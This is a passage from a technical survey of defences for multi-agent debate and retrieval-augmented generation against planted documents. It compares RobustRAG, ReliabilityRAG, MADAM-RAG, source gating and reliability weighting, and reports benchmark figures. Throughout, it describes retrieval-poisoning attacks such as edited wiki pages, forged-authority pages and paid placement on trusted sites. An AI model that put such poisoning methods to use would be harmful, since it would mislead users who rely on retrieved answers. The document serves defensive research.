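Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks without planted text, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five of Llama 3.1 8B, both models from 2024. With Qwen, the vote averaged 76.9% accuracy and the best form of debate 73.8%. Most of that gap came from arithmetic, and the two methods were practically equal on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, the vote averaged 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%. The agents' mean accuracy barely changed from one round of debate to the next, as the theory predicts.

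The researchers then deliberately broke the neutrality. When they locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answers. They also tested two practical versions: one kept an agent's answer if it matched the previous majority, and the other sometimes had the agent copy that majority. These reached 75–76%, still just below the simple vote. Such rules carry an extra risk with planted text, since they would reinforce a majority that had been exposed to it.

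Debate can also make errors harder to notice while barely changing accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debates among three agents scored about one percentage point above the initial vote with Qwen and Gemma models, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. But the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer consistently rose.

Newer models may hardly change their answers during debate. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling debate 50 opinion questions in groups of two or three. Agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10–19% when told to be hostile. Yet they kept their initial answer in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. When Qian secretly told one agent to oppose another, the second agent changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary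 debates.

Merely stating an answer had a much larger effect, raising the probability that Qwen3.8-27B would choose the same option again from 46% to 93%. This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that several models resisted a false sentence better once they had answered from memory.

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so these debates could not have improved accuracy, and agents may be more willing to change their minds about facts. Qian suggests that the agents had little reason to change their positions because they shared the same prompt and knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools, but did not test this. Experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that giving agents different information can help or harm, because debate can spread both true and false information. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a helpful true passage produced 48–81% of the benefit of informing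 all three, while giving one agent a false passage caused 25–28% of the harm of misinforming all three. On CWQ the difference between these shares was smaller, and for GLM it was absent.

### Conditions for a useful debate

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate two requirements. At least one agent must propose the correct answer, and the process that produces the final answer must recognise it even when the majority is wrong. They split the gain over a vote into three parts:

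gain = H·R + U·I − V·L.

H is the share of questions on which some agent starts with the right answer but the majority is wrong, and R is the share of those questions that the debate gets right. U is the share of questions on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the share of those that the debate gets right. V is the share of questions on which the majority starts with the right answer, and L is the share of those that the debate gets wrong.

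Take the library's models when all three have read the wiki page. Exactly one of them is right 44.1% of the time, and the majority is right 21.6% of the time. If a debate rescues half of the first group and spoils a tenth of the second, and no correct answer appears from nowhere, it gains

0.441 × 0.5 − 0.216 × 0.1 = 0.199.

With only one model exposed, H is 0.129 and V is 0.864. The same debate then loses about 0.02, because there are few wrong answers left to correct and many more right answers to overturn.

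Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary debate with a vote among 20 samples on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, matching the number of model responses. Debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. Most of the difference came from 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. The older Qwen2.5-3B gained little or nothing from debate, which suggests that the ability to recognise a correct minority depends on the model.

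Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare the neutral result of Choi and colleagues with a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues that is more favourable to debate. In Hu's model, agents infer a hidden concept behind the question and treat one another's responses as evidence about it. Debate can beat the initial vote if at least one initial response fits the true concept better than it fits any other, and some further conditions hold. Yoa and colleagues consider the two theories compatible. Debate is neutral when the agents are alike and merely count answers, but it can correct errors when one response carries a stronger signal.

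This "correct seed" offers less protection against planted text than it may seem to. Under the amplification theorem, a group with such a response is more likely to be right than one without it. The theorem doesn't establish whether the group can also withstand a convincing false response, which an agent would treat as evidence in the same way. In tests on reasoning benchmarks, Yoa and colleagues saved tokens by having a lead agent consult others only when its own answer looked uncertain, but a lead agent that had confidently adopted a planted date might never consult them.

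The instructions that debaters receive also matter. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) analyse debate as a game in which two agents send messages to a judge. If each agent is rewarded only for winning, there is always an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing about the truth from the messages, so competition alone does not guarantee improvement. If the agents are rewarded for agreeing, they may drop disagreements that would have changed the verdict. If they instead aim to supply missing evidence, the judge does better whenever their messages contain information it did not already have.

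The researchers tested debate on finding errors in model-written text, using older models such as GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1. Competitive debate scored 14–45 points below the stronger single agent for four of six pairs of models. Only collaborative debate beat the stronger agent on average. It required debaters to support their claims with exact quotations, which software then checked. This check catches invented evidence, but a debater can still pass it by quoting the edited wiki page word for word.

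Training can also provide the missing signal. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion to the model of Choi and colleagues, and shows that belief in the correct answer rises on average if training makes these critiques favour the truth. An agent can often check a mathematical argument by reworking it, but it has to rely on documents to check a fact such as the opening date of a lighthouse.

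### Showing the agents the conflict

Many systems settle a conflict between documents or stored facts before any agent sees it. Some keep the newest statement, and others keep the one with the highest trust score. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (November 2026), Khan, Khalid and colleagues tested whether debaters do better when they see the conflicting statements.

DebateGraph stores facts from long conversations as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "lighthouse, opened in, 1887". Two entries conflict if they share the subject and relation but have different objects. The researchers planted a false entry for each of 122 questions, chose an object of the right type, and dated it 30 days later so that a rule favouring recent facts would select it. Three agents, all running gpt-oss-120b, debated for two rounds before a judge gave the final answer. The agents received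 only the top-ranked statement in one version, and the whole ranked list in the other, with each statement's writer, trust score and amount of supporting evidence.

The system gave the planted answer to 22 of the 122 questions with only the winner, and to 7 with the full list. On 17 questions only one version gave the planted answer, and on 16 of those it was the winner-only version. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, rose from 0.116 to 0.456 with the full list. The full list used only about 2% more tokens per question.

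Accuracy rose partly because the list contains the correct statement, which the other version had often removed. The study also compares two kinds of debate but does not include a vote among agents that see the same lists. It therefore supports showing agents the conflict, but does not establish that they need to debate it.

The first version of the experiment nearly missed the effect. Its search considered at most 40 stored facts per question and found only 12 of the 51 planted contradictions. Successful attacks fell only from 5 to 3, which could easily be chance. Raising the limit to 200 revealed more of the contradictions, but it also made the attack more successful when the agents saw only the winner. Attack success had been low in the first version partly because the planted facts never reached the debaters.

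A repeat with Wikipedia paragraphs from HotpotQA gave weaker results. Accuracy improved on the questions where the search returned a conflict, but the improvement over all questions was not statistically clear, and successful attacks fell only from 3 to 2 out of 67. Khan and colleagues tested only one model, on simple facts with one correct value. Giving the agents the entire conversation was still more accurate than any form of retrieval, but used about 13 times as many tokens.

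The library could do the equivalent by telling the agents that a newspaper gives 1887 and a recently edited wiki page gives 1902. This works only if the search returns both sources. If the three highest-scoring chunks all repeat the edit, the agents see no conflict.

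## Reading each document separately before combining answers

Debate begins after a planted page has entered at least one agent's context window. The library could instead limit the page's influence by having its software fetch ten documents, give each one, with the question, to a separate run of the model, and combine the ten answers. The run that reads the edited wiki page may answer 1902, but the page cannot change how another run reads the newspaper.

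Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) called this strategy isolate-then-aggregate in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* and built a defence on it, RobustRAG. In the library's earlier votes, several models could read the same wiki page, so one planted page could corrupt most of the votes. When each document has its own reader, a planted page can corrupt only one vote. The result then depends on how many of the retrieved documents are planted, which adding more models does not change.

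### A vote among ten documents

Suppose at most two of the library's ten documents are planted. Of the eight honest ones, five lead the model to answer 1887, one (a guidebook with a mistake) leads it to answer 1902, and two do not mention the date. The planted documents can add at most two votes to 1902, for a total of three, so 1887 wins with five votes whatever they contain.

In general, let v₁ be the number of honest votes for the leading answer, v₂ the number for the runner-up, and k′ the largest number of planted documents. The leader is safe if

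v₁ − v₂ > k′.

Here the lead is 5 − 1 = 4, which is more than 2. A third planted document would add a vote for 1902 and push an honest document out of the top ten. If the lost document supported 1887, the vote would be tied at four each and the guarantee would no longer hold. If it did not mention the date, 1887 would still win by five to four.

If five of the ten retrieved documents are planted, the other five can only tie the vote, even when they all agree. If all ten are planted, the vote is unanimous for the planted answer, 1902. The main experiments by Zou and colleagues came close to this second case, since planted texts took 96% of the retrieved places and no vote over those places could have recovered the right answer.

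The margin is usually smaller than the number of documents suggests, because many of them do not answer the question. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found in *ReliabilityRAG* that, on average, only 26% of the documents Google Search returned for one set of test questions, and 31% for another, contained the correct answer word for word. Ten such documents would supply about three votes for the correct answer, so three planted documents could match them.

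Editing a page can also do more damage than adding one. If the wiki page used to give 1887, the edit moves its vote from 1887 to 1902, so the lead shrinks by two. For 1887 to survive k′ such edits, its original lead must be greater than 2k′.

### Certified robustness

A test with a known attack shows only how well the defence handles that attack. Xiang and colleagues point out that stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned defences that had passed such tests. They therefore calculate a certificate, a lower limit that holds for every text an attacker could write. Let M(r, a) equal 1 if the response r contains the correct answer a, and 0 if it does not. The certified score for a question is

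τ = min M(r′, a),

where the minimum covers every response r′ that the system could give with up to k′ planted documents of any content, in any position. If τ is 1, no such attack can make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the user's question. Certified accuracy is the average of τ over a set of test questions.

When answers are combined by vote, the researchers remove the k′ lowest-ranked honest documents, which planted ones would push out, and count the votes of the rest. They certify the question if the correct answer leads by more than k′ votes. This calculation requires clean documents and a known answer, so it describes the system's performance on a test set. The library could not use it to check whether today's answer about the lighthouse is safe.

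### Combining free text

Votes are easy to count in a multiple-choice test, but in free text, different wordings of the same answer can split the vote, as happened in the *SMSR* experiments. RobustRAG addresses this problem in two ways.

**Keyword aggregation** works as follows:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, or replies that it does not know.
2. Software extracts the informative words and short phrases from each answer, such as names and numbers. It counts each one only once per answer, so a planted document cannot gain weight by repeating itself.
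3. It keeps the words whose count is at least min(αn, β), where n is the number of runs that gave an answer and α and β are settings.
4. The model answers the question again from the surviving words, in alphabetical order, without seeing any documents.

In the library's example, six honest and two planted documents produce answers, so n is 8. With the settings for short answers, α = 0.2 and β = 3, the threshold is 1.6. Both dates are kept, 1887 with a count of five and 1902 with three, and the model has to choose between them without being given the counts. With the settings for long answers, α = 0.4 and β = 4, the threshold is 3.2 and only 1887 is kept. Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds protect better but remove more useful words.

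To certify a question, they sort the words into those that always survive, those that never do, and those whose survival depends on what the attacker does. They then run the last step with every combination of these undecided words and check that each resulting answer is correct. If more than 15 words are undecided, they count the question as uncertified.

**Decoding aggregation** combines the runs as the model writes. For each new token, every run produces a probability for each candidate, based on its own document and the text written so far. The system adds these probabilities across runs. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, the system writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without any documents, which no planted text can influence.

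Adding up the probabilities from each document limits an attacker because no document can add more than 1 to a token's total. Suppose eight honest documents give "1887" a total of 5.2 and "1902" a total of 1.3, treating each year as one token. Two planted documents can raise the total for "1902" by at most 2, to 3.3, which is still below 5.2. The method needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, and Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5 because it would have taken too many calls to OpenAI's API.

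### Clean and certified accuracy

The tests used 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about the news, and 100 from Natural Questions. Each question came with ten documents from Google results, and the certificates allow for one planted document among the ten. The three models, Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, date from 2023. The multiple-choice rows use a plain vote, and the other rows use keyword aggregation.

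| Test and model | No defence, clean documents | RobustRAG, clean documents | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, Llama 2 | 79.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, Mistral | 69% | 71.0% | 38.0% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, Llama 2 | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, GPT-3.5 | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
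| Natural Questions, Llama 2 | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

A system without the defence has a certified accuracy of zero, since one document might change any of its answers. On RealtimeQA, certified accuracy falls by about half when the model has to write its own answer. However, an attacker may not be able to spoil every uncertified question. When the researchers planted one false document per question, Mistral with keyword aggregation answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, while the undefended system fell to 16%. The defence also reduced the attack success rate, which counts any response containing the attacker's answer, from 80% to 15%. Accuracy under the best possible attack lies between the certified 38% and the measured 72%.

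The certificates weaken as the attacker gains power. If the attacker can alter any one original document instead of adding one, Mistral's certified accuracy drops from 71% to 59% on multiple choice, and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions with decoding aggregation. With three planted documents out of ten, more than half of the multiple-choice questions remain certified. With five, none do, as expected from the vote count.

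Keyword aggregation makes long answers worse even when the documents are clean. On short biographies, scored from 0 to 100 by another model, it lowered GPT-3.5's score from 76.6 to 59.4. A list of common keywords leaves out much of what a biography needs.

### The largest consistent set

ReliabilityRAG (Shen et al., NeurIPS 2025) avoids this loss by using the separate answers only to choose documents. The language model first answers from each document alone, and the system drops documents for which it answers that it does not know. A smaller natural language inference model then classifies every pair of answers as agreeing, contradicting each other or neither. The system draws a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other. It looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set, and gives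 those documents to the language model in full.

If several sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. Suppose the library's search returns four pages, and the first and third give 1887 while the second and fourth give 1902. Each pair is consistent, so the system keeps the first and third. This makes sense if the top of a search ranking is harder for attackers to reach than the bottom. But if the edited wiki page ranks first, the rule favours its answer.

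If the contradiction checker makes no errors, this method selects exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted. This assumes that the honest documents agree with one another and that each planted document contradicts all of them. The honest documents then form a consistent set of k − k′ documents, where k is the number retrieved and k′ is the number planted. Any consistent set that includes a planted document must exclude every honest one, so it has at most k′ members and is smaller.

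Shen and colleagues also proved a result for imperfect checkers. Let m be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the checker sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a planted answer. If at most a fifth of the documents are planted and

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1)/((1 + δ)em),

the chance that a planted document enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. Here e is about 2.718, μ is a constant below one half, and δ is a small positive constant. For 20 documents with four planted, setting μ to 0.25 allows the checker to miss almost a quarter of the real contradictions, but it may invent one in only 1.6% of honest pairs.

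That second limit is hard to meet. The checker chose the right label for about 91% of sentence pairs in a standard test and 70% in a deliberately difficult one. These figures cover all three labels, so they do not give ε₁ directly. In simulations with an ε₁ of 5%, the chance of choosing a planted document stayed near zero until about three of ten documents, or seven of 20, were planted.

The proof also assumes that the checker's errors on different pairs are independent. This is doubtful for planted text, because honest answers tend to say the same thing. If the checker misses the contradiction between a planted answer and one honest answer, it may well miss the contradictions with the other honest answers too.

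The next table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, when one of its ten documents contained a false account. RealtimeQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and biography figures are scores from 0 to 100.

| Method | RealtimeQA, clean | Planted first | Planted last | Biographies, clean | Planted first | Planted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 45 | 55 | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
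| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 67 | 68 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance on clean documents, even for biographies, but it isolates documents less strictly. Once a planted document gets into the chosen set, the model reads it alongside the clean ones, so the planted text can again affect how the model interprets them.

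One experiment suggests that the contradiction checks are not the only source of the benefit. Shen and colleagues randomly reversed the checker's verdicts while one document carried injected instructions. Reversing half of the verdicts made them uninformative, but even an arbitrary selection of documents often leaves out a single planted one, and Mistral still answered 51–55% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly. Without a defence, it answered 49% correctly when the planted document ranked first and 12% when it ranked last.

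Several planted pages that agree can form a consistent set, much like the apparently independent pages in SearchGEO. The method cannot distinguish a consistent set written by one author from one written by many.

### Sampling from fifty documents

The time needed to find the largest consistent set can double with each extra document, so Shen and colleagues sample from long lists. In their tests, the system drew 20 pairs of documents from a list of 50, had the model answer from each pair, and then looked for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. Each document's chance of selection was 0.9 times that of the document ranked just above it.

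If planted documents hold a share η of the total weight, a sample of two is clean with probability (1 − η)². With η = 0.1 this is 0.81. By a standard inequality for repeated trials, the chance that fewer than half of 20 samples are clean is at most

exp(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) = 0.021.

With Mistral on RealtimeQA, the system selected a single planted document for 61.4% of the questions when it ranked first of 50, 12.3% when it ranked 25th, and 0.8% when it ranked last. The first figure is surprisingly high, because a planted document at the top of the list holds only about 10% of the weight, and the formula suggests that the defence should nearly always exclude it. Shen and colleagues explain that many of the 50 documents were irrelevant. Once the system discards those, the planted document's share of the remaining weight is much larger than 10%.

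When the planted document ranked first, attacks therefore succeeded more often against the sampling version than against RobustRAG. The sampling version is better suited to a search engine whose top results are hard to manipulate than to the library's search, which ranks pages only by similarity to the question.

### One agent per document

A vote or a consistent set is meant to find one answer, but some questions have several. If Orrin Bay had an older lighthouse that opened in 1821, a page about it would contradict the newspaper without being wrong. Wang, Prasad and colleagues designed MADAM-RAG for such cases (*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, 2025). It gives each document to its own agent, which answers from that document alone. Another call to the same model, the aggregator, then combines the answers and explains the result. The agents see this summary and may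 revise their answers. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

In their example, a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player and another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name. A third falsely gives 1998 for the basketball player. The system should report the first two years, explain which man each belongs to and leave out the third.

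To test this, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. Each question has one to three correct answers, and one to three documents support each answer. The researchers added up to two documents in which they replaced the correct answer with a false one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. Each question has 5.53 documents on average. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no false ones.

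The table compares MADAM-RAG with a single prompt that contains all the documents, using models from 2024. FaithEval includes false documents, and each question has one correct answer. AmbigDocs has no planted errors, but each question has several correct answers.

| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, single prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
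| Qwen2.5-72B, single prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, single prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG helps most when a question is ambiguous or some of the documents are false, but the gains are small when both problems occur together. For Llama, the difference on RAMDocs is nine questions out of 500.

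The debate seems to contribute less than the aggregator. On FaithEval with Llama, adding the aggregator raised accuracy by 19 points, while increasing the debate from one round to three, with the aggregator in place, added 5.3. Part of the 19-point gain comes from the scoring, because without an aggregator the system joined all the agents' answers, and one false answer was enough to fail the question. Wang and colleagues did not compare the system with a plain vote over the same separate readings.

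They also tested the effect of uneven evidence. For 200 questions with two correct answers, they kept one document supporting one answer and increased the number supporting the other from one to three. The accuracy of the single prompt fell by up to 8%, as the model tended to drop the answer with less support, while MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less. In another test, they kept one document for each of two correct answers and increased the number of false documents from one to three. All methods became much less accurate, though MADAM-RAG remained the most accurate.

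MADAM-RAG has no certified guarantee of robustness. Its aggregator is a language model that reads every agent's output, including that of the agent with the planted document, so false claims can spread from the first summary onwards. A system that keeps answers supported by only one document also needs some basis other than the number of supporting documents for rejecting a planted answer that has just one.

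### Other ways to define an honest majority

Two defences from 2026 compare numerical representations instead of taking a vote among answers, which requires fewer calls to the main model. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every subset of n documents from the k retrieved ones and represents each subset by its embeddings. It then finds the subset at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of all subsets. The model answers from a weighted average of that subset's embeddings.

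This requires most subsets to be clean, which is stricter than requiring most documents to be clean. Eight documents taken three at a time form 56 subsets. One planted document leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, which is less than half. A vote among the eight individual documents could withstand three planted ones if all the clean documents gave the same answer. The main tests used eight texts per question and planted 20% of them, or 1.6 on average, so the condition may not have held for every question.

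The guarantee also differs from RobustRAG's in that it only limits how far planted documents can shift the selected embeddings. It does not establish that the answer is correct, since two passages about the lighthouse that differ only in the date would have very similar embeddings.

In the experiments, PRA-RAG produced the attacker's answer less often than RobustRAG but was not always more accurate. With Mistral-7B and PoisonedRAG texts on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 3% of questions against PRA-RAG and 24% against RobustRAG. PRA-RAG answered 37% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. With GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, four kinds of attack on three question sets succeeded in 0–9% of cases, and accuracy under attack was 41–59%.

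*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that most of the documents are not poisoned. It passes the question through a separate open model, once alone and once with each document, and measures how each document changes the model's internal state. It then subtracts the change common to all the documents and discards those whose remaining change is far from the majority's. The main model answers once, from at most half of the documents (rounded up).

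Quan and colleagues proved that the selected documents contain no planted text if the honest documents cluster together and every planted one lies at least a certain distance from all of them. They acknowledge that not every false document will be that far away. Shen and colleagues had criticised an earlier defence, TrustRAG, for a similar assumption about embeddings, since attackers have good reason to make planted text resemble honest text. ReliabilityRAG instead relies on the planted answer contradicting the honest ones, which is harder to avoid for an attacker who wants a different answer.

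### The price of separate reading

For ten documents, RobustRAG's keyword method and ReliabilityRAG each call the main model 11 times, and ReliabilityRAG also compares up to 45 pairs of answers. MADAM-RAG may need 33 calls, with ten agents and an aggregator in each of three rounds. The delay grows less than the number of calls, because each call reads only one document and many can run at the same time. Xiang and colleagues measured response times of 1.16 to 3.65 times those of an undefended system. ReliabilityRAG with Mistral took 0.61 seconds instead of 0.17. Delay also depends heavily on implementation. In tests by Tan and colleagues, RobustRAG took about 26 seconds per question and PRA-RAG about six.

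A more basic problem is that sometimes no single document contains the answer. Suppose a visitor asks who was mayor when the lighthouse opened. The newspaper gives the year 1887, and the council minutes name the mayor for that year. A model that reads either document alone should reply "I don't know". RobustRAG then has nothing to count, and ReliabilityRAG drops both documents before it builds its graph.

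RobustRAG can give each run a group of documents instead of one. With groups of three, decoding aggregation recovered the seven points it had lost with Mistral on clean RealtimeQA documents. But ten documents make only four such groups, and two planted documents can affect half of them. Grouping also brings the right documents together only by chance. If the newspaper and the minutes appear at random places in the ranking, the chance that they share a group is one in nine with groups of two and one in five with groups of three. Xiang and colleagues limited their tests to questions that one document can answer, and suggest breaking harder ones into simpler questions.

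Evidence on the size of this loss is mixed. On clean HotpotQA documents, Tan and colleagues found that RobustRAG scored 57% with Mistral, compared with 55% for the undefended system, but 44% with Vicuna-7B, compared with 55% undefended. The models may be able to answer many of these questions from one page or from what they already know.

Counting documents can also suppress a correct minority without any attack. Suppose six guidebooks copied a wrong opening date from one another and only the harbour authority's original record has the right one. Separate reading gives the mistake six votes, although it comes from a single source. ReliabilityRAG would also discard the record, even if it ranked first, because it uses rank only to choose between sets of equal size. These methods cannot distinguish the record from a planted page, since each is one document that contradicts the rest.

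## Admitting documents by who published them

Source gating admits documents to the context window according to who published them or how reliable their origin is. It automates the check a librarian would make to tell the harbour authority's record from a planted page. Unlike a vote, a gate can work even when planted pages outnumber genuine ones, because it acts before any model reads the pages.

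### An approved list

The strictest gate admits only documents from publishers that somebody has approved in advance. The library could index only its scanned newspapers, the council minutes and the harbour authority's archive. It would need a list of approved publishers and a reliable way to tell who published each document. The library would apply the gate when it builds its index, while a system that searches the web would apply it to the addresses that a search returns. An attacker would then gain nothing by editing the wiki and would have to get text into an approved source.

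Hacking an approved site is one way to do that, and paying is another. In June 2026, the Chinese outlet 上观新闻 carried a Beijing Youth Daily investigation into companies that sell visibility in AI answers (*“让AI提到你”成了一门新生意，AI信源治理成新课题*, 2026). An employee of one company said it buys space on trade and local news sites because models give established media more weight. The employee was describing a service for sale, so this is weak evidence about how models behave, but it suggests that sellers already see trusted sites as a way to get into AI answers. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) addresses this by recording commercial ties between a source and its subject, such as affiliate links, separately from whether the source supports the claim.

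An approved list also does not settle what to do when its sources disagree. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) had a system answer each of a set of real questions from transplant patients using the handbooks of several medical institutions. The answer could change with the handbook, and better retrieval revealed far more disagreement than earlier estimates had suggested.

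### Excluding sites that the public can edit

A looser filter admits everything except user-generated content. It needs a list of sites to block and is usually applied to search results before the system reads them. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this on Co-STORM, one of the three research systems they had attacked. They blocked eight platforms (Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora) and ran all 176 questions with and without the block.

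| Average per question | No blocking | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| User-generated pages retrieved | 2.1 | 0 |
| Entries in the system's notes | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

A language model trained to grade text gives ratings for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the quality score is the average of the four. Diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the sources' embeddings, so it rises when sources differ more in content.

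In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues conclude that dropping user-generated content blocks the attack but degrades the reports. The evidence for both claims is weaker than the abstract suggests. They do not report testing the attack with the block switched on. The block's success follows from the experiment's design, because they planted text only on the blocked platforms and no report had mentioned an invented name without exposure to planted text. The block would not affect text planted elsewhere.

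The researchers call the measured changes in quality small. They argue that their measures would miss much of the real loss, because the quality score mostly reflects how well the language model writes, and the diversity measure does not fully capture the first-person experience that people look for in forums. That is plausible, but it means the test did not establish how much worse the reports became. Co-STORM ran no extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so a system that did might lose less quality. OmniThink might lose more, because it retrieves only about six pages per question and nearly a quarter of them are user-generated.

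The block rejected about 17% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved when nobody had tampered with the results. If all the retrieved pages were legitimate, the false-positive rate was about 17%.

A fixed list also misses sites. The Orrin Bay history wiki is on none of the eight platforms, so this block would have let the false date through. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Mochizuki and colleagues in which 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy for outsiders to modify. Blocking Wikipedia also removes a great deal of well-checked text, although the checks sometimes fail badly. One editor of the Chinese edition wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and nobody exposed them for more than a decade.

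### Weighting sources

Instead of excluding a source, a system can lower its rank. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s).

Here, s is the source type of document d. The weight λ is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The researchers chose these values by judgement. The system first retrieves three times as many documents as it needs, then reorders them by the new score.

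In the library's search, the newspaper's score becomes 0.83 × 0.75 = 0.62, and the guidebook's becomes 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 if it counts as an organisation's report. The wiki page falls from 0.78 to 0.31. The council minute about repainting the tower falls only from 0.61 to 0.55 and takes third place, although it does not mention the opening. If the wiki's editor could label the page as a government document, it would score 0.70 and rank first.

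The published test used only ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of them planted. The weights reduced the number of planted documents in the 50 retrieved places from 16 to 14. The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two, probably because the weights also pushed out legitimate documents from low-ranked sources. The share of relevant documents rose from 48% to 72%. But the test was easy because every planted document was correctly labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker who forged the labels would avoid the penalty.

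Letting the language model judge sources runs into the same difficulty. In *Whose Facts Win?*, 13 open models from 2024 and 2025 chose between two conflicting facts attributed to invented sources. Nearly all of them favoured invented governments and newspapers over invented individuals and social media users. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that an unauthenticated claim about where evidence comes from changes how much weight a model gives it. SearchGEO's forged-authority pages exploited this tendency. In *ConflictScore*, prompting gpt-oss-20b to rate the trustworthiness of each document before revising its answers raised its score on a test of common misconceptions only from 85.03 to 85.19.

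### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

Weights need not be guesses. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate them by comparing what different sources say, without human fact-checkers:

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each of a set of test questions, the system answers from each source separately, and a weighted vote picks the winning answer.
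3. The estimated reliability ŵ of a source is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out questions on which it has nothing relevant.
4. The source's new weight is v = Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the weights settle.

With five sources, one that matches the winning answers 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.5, and one that matches them 30% of the time gets 0.5. Two sources of the first kind outvote three of the second by 7.0 to 1.5. When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant material, then takes a weighted vote among them.

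The researchers tried the estimation step on three real sources whose claims people had already checked. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, judged each claim using the top 20 Google News results.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| Breaking-news account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

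The estimates rank the sources correctly and are fairly accurate, but these cases were favourable because other outlets had covered most of the claims. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to struggle with specialised subjects, where there is little to compare. They also warn that someone could hack a reliable account and publish many falsehoods before the next update of the weights.

A source can have a high average reliability and still contain a planted lie, even without a sudden change. If the system tests the Orrin Bay wiki on 200 questions and only the answer from the lighthouse page is wrong, the wiki's reliability is 99.5%, and the false date gets almost full weight in the vote.

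### Agreement among copies

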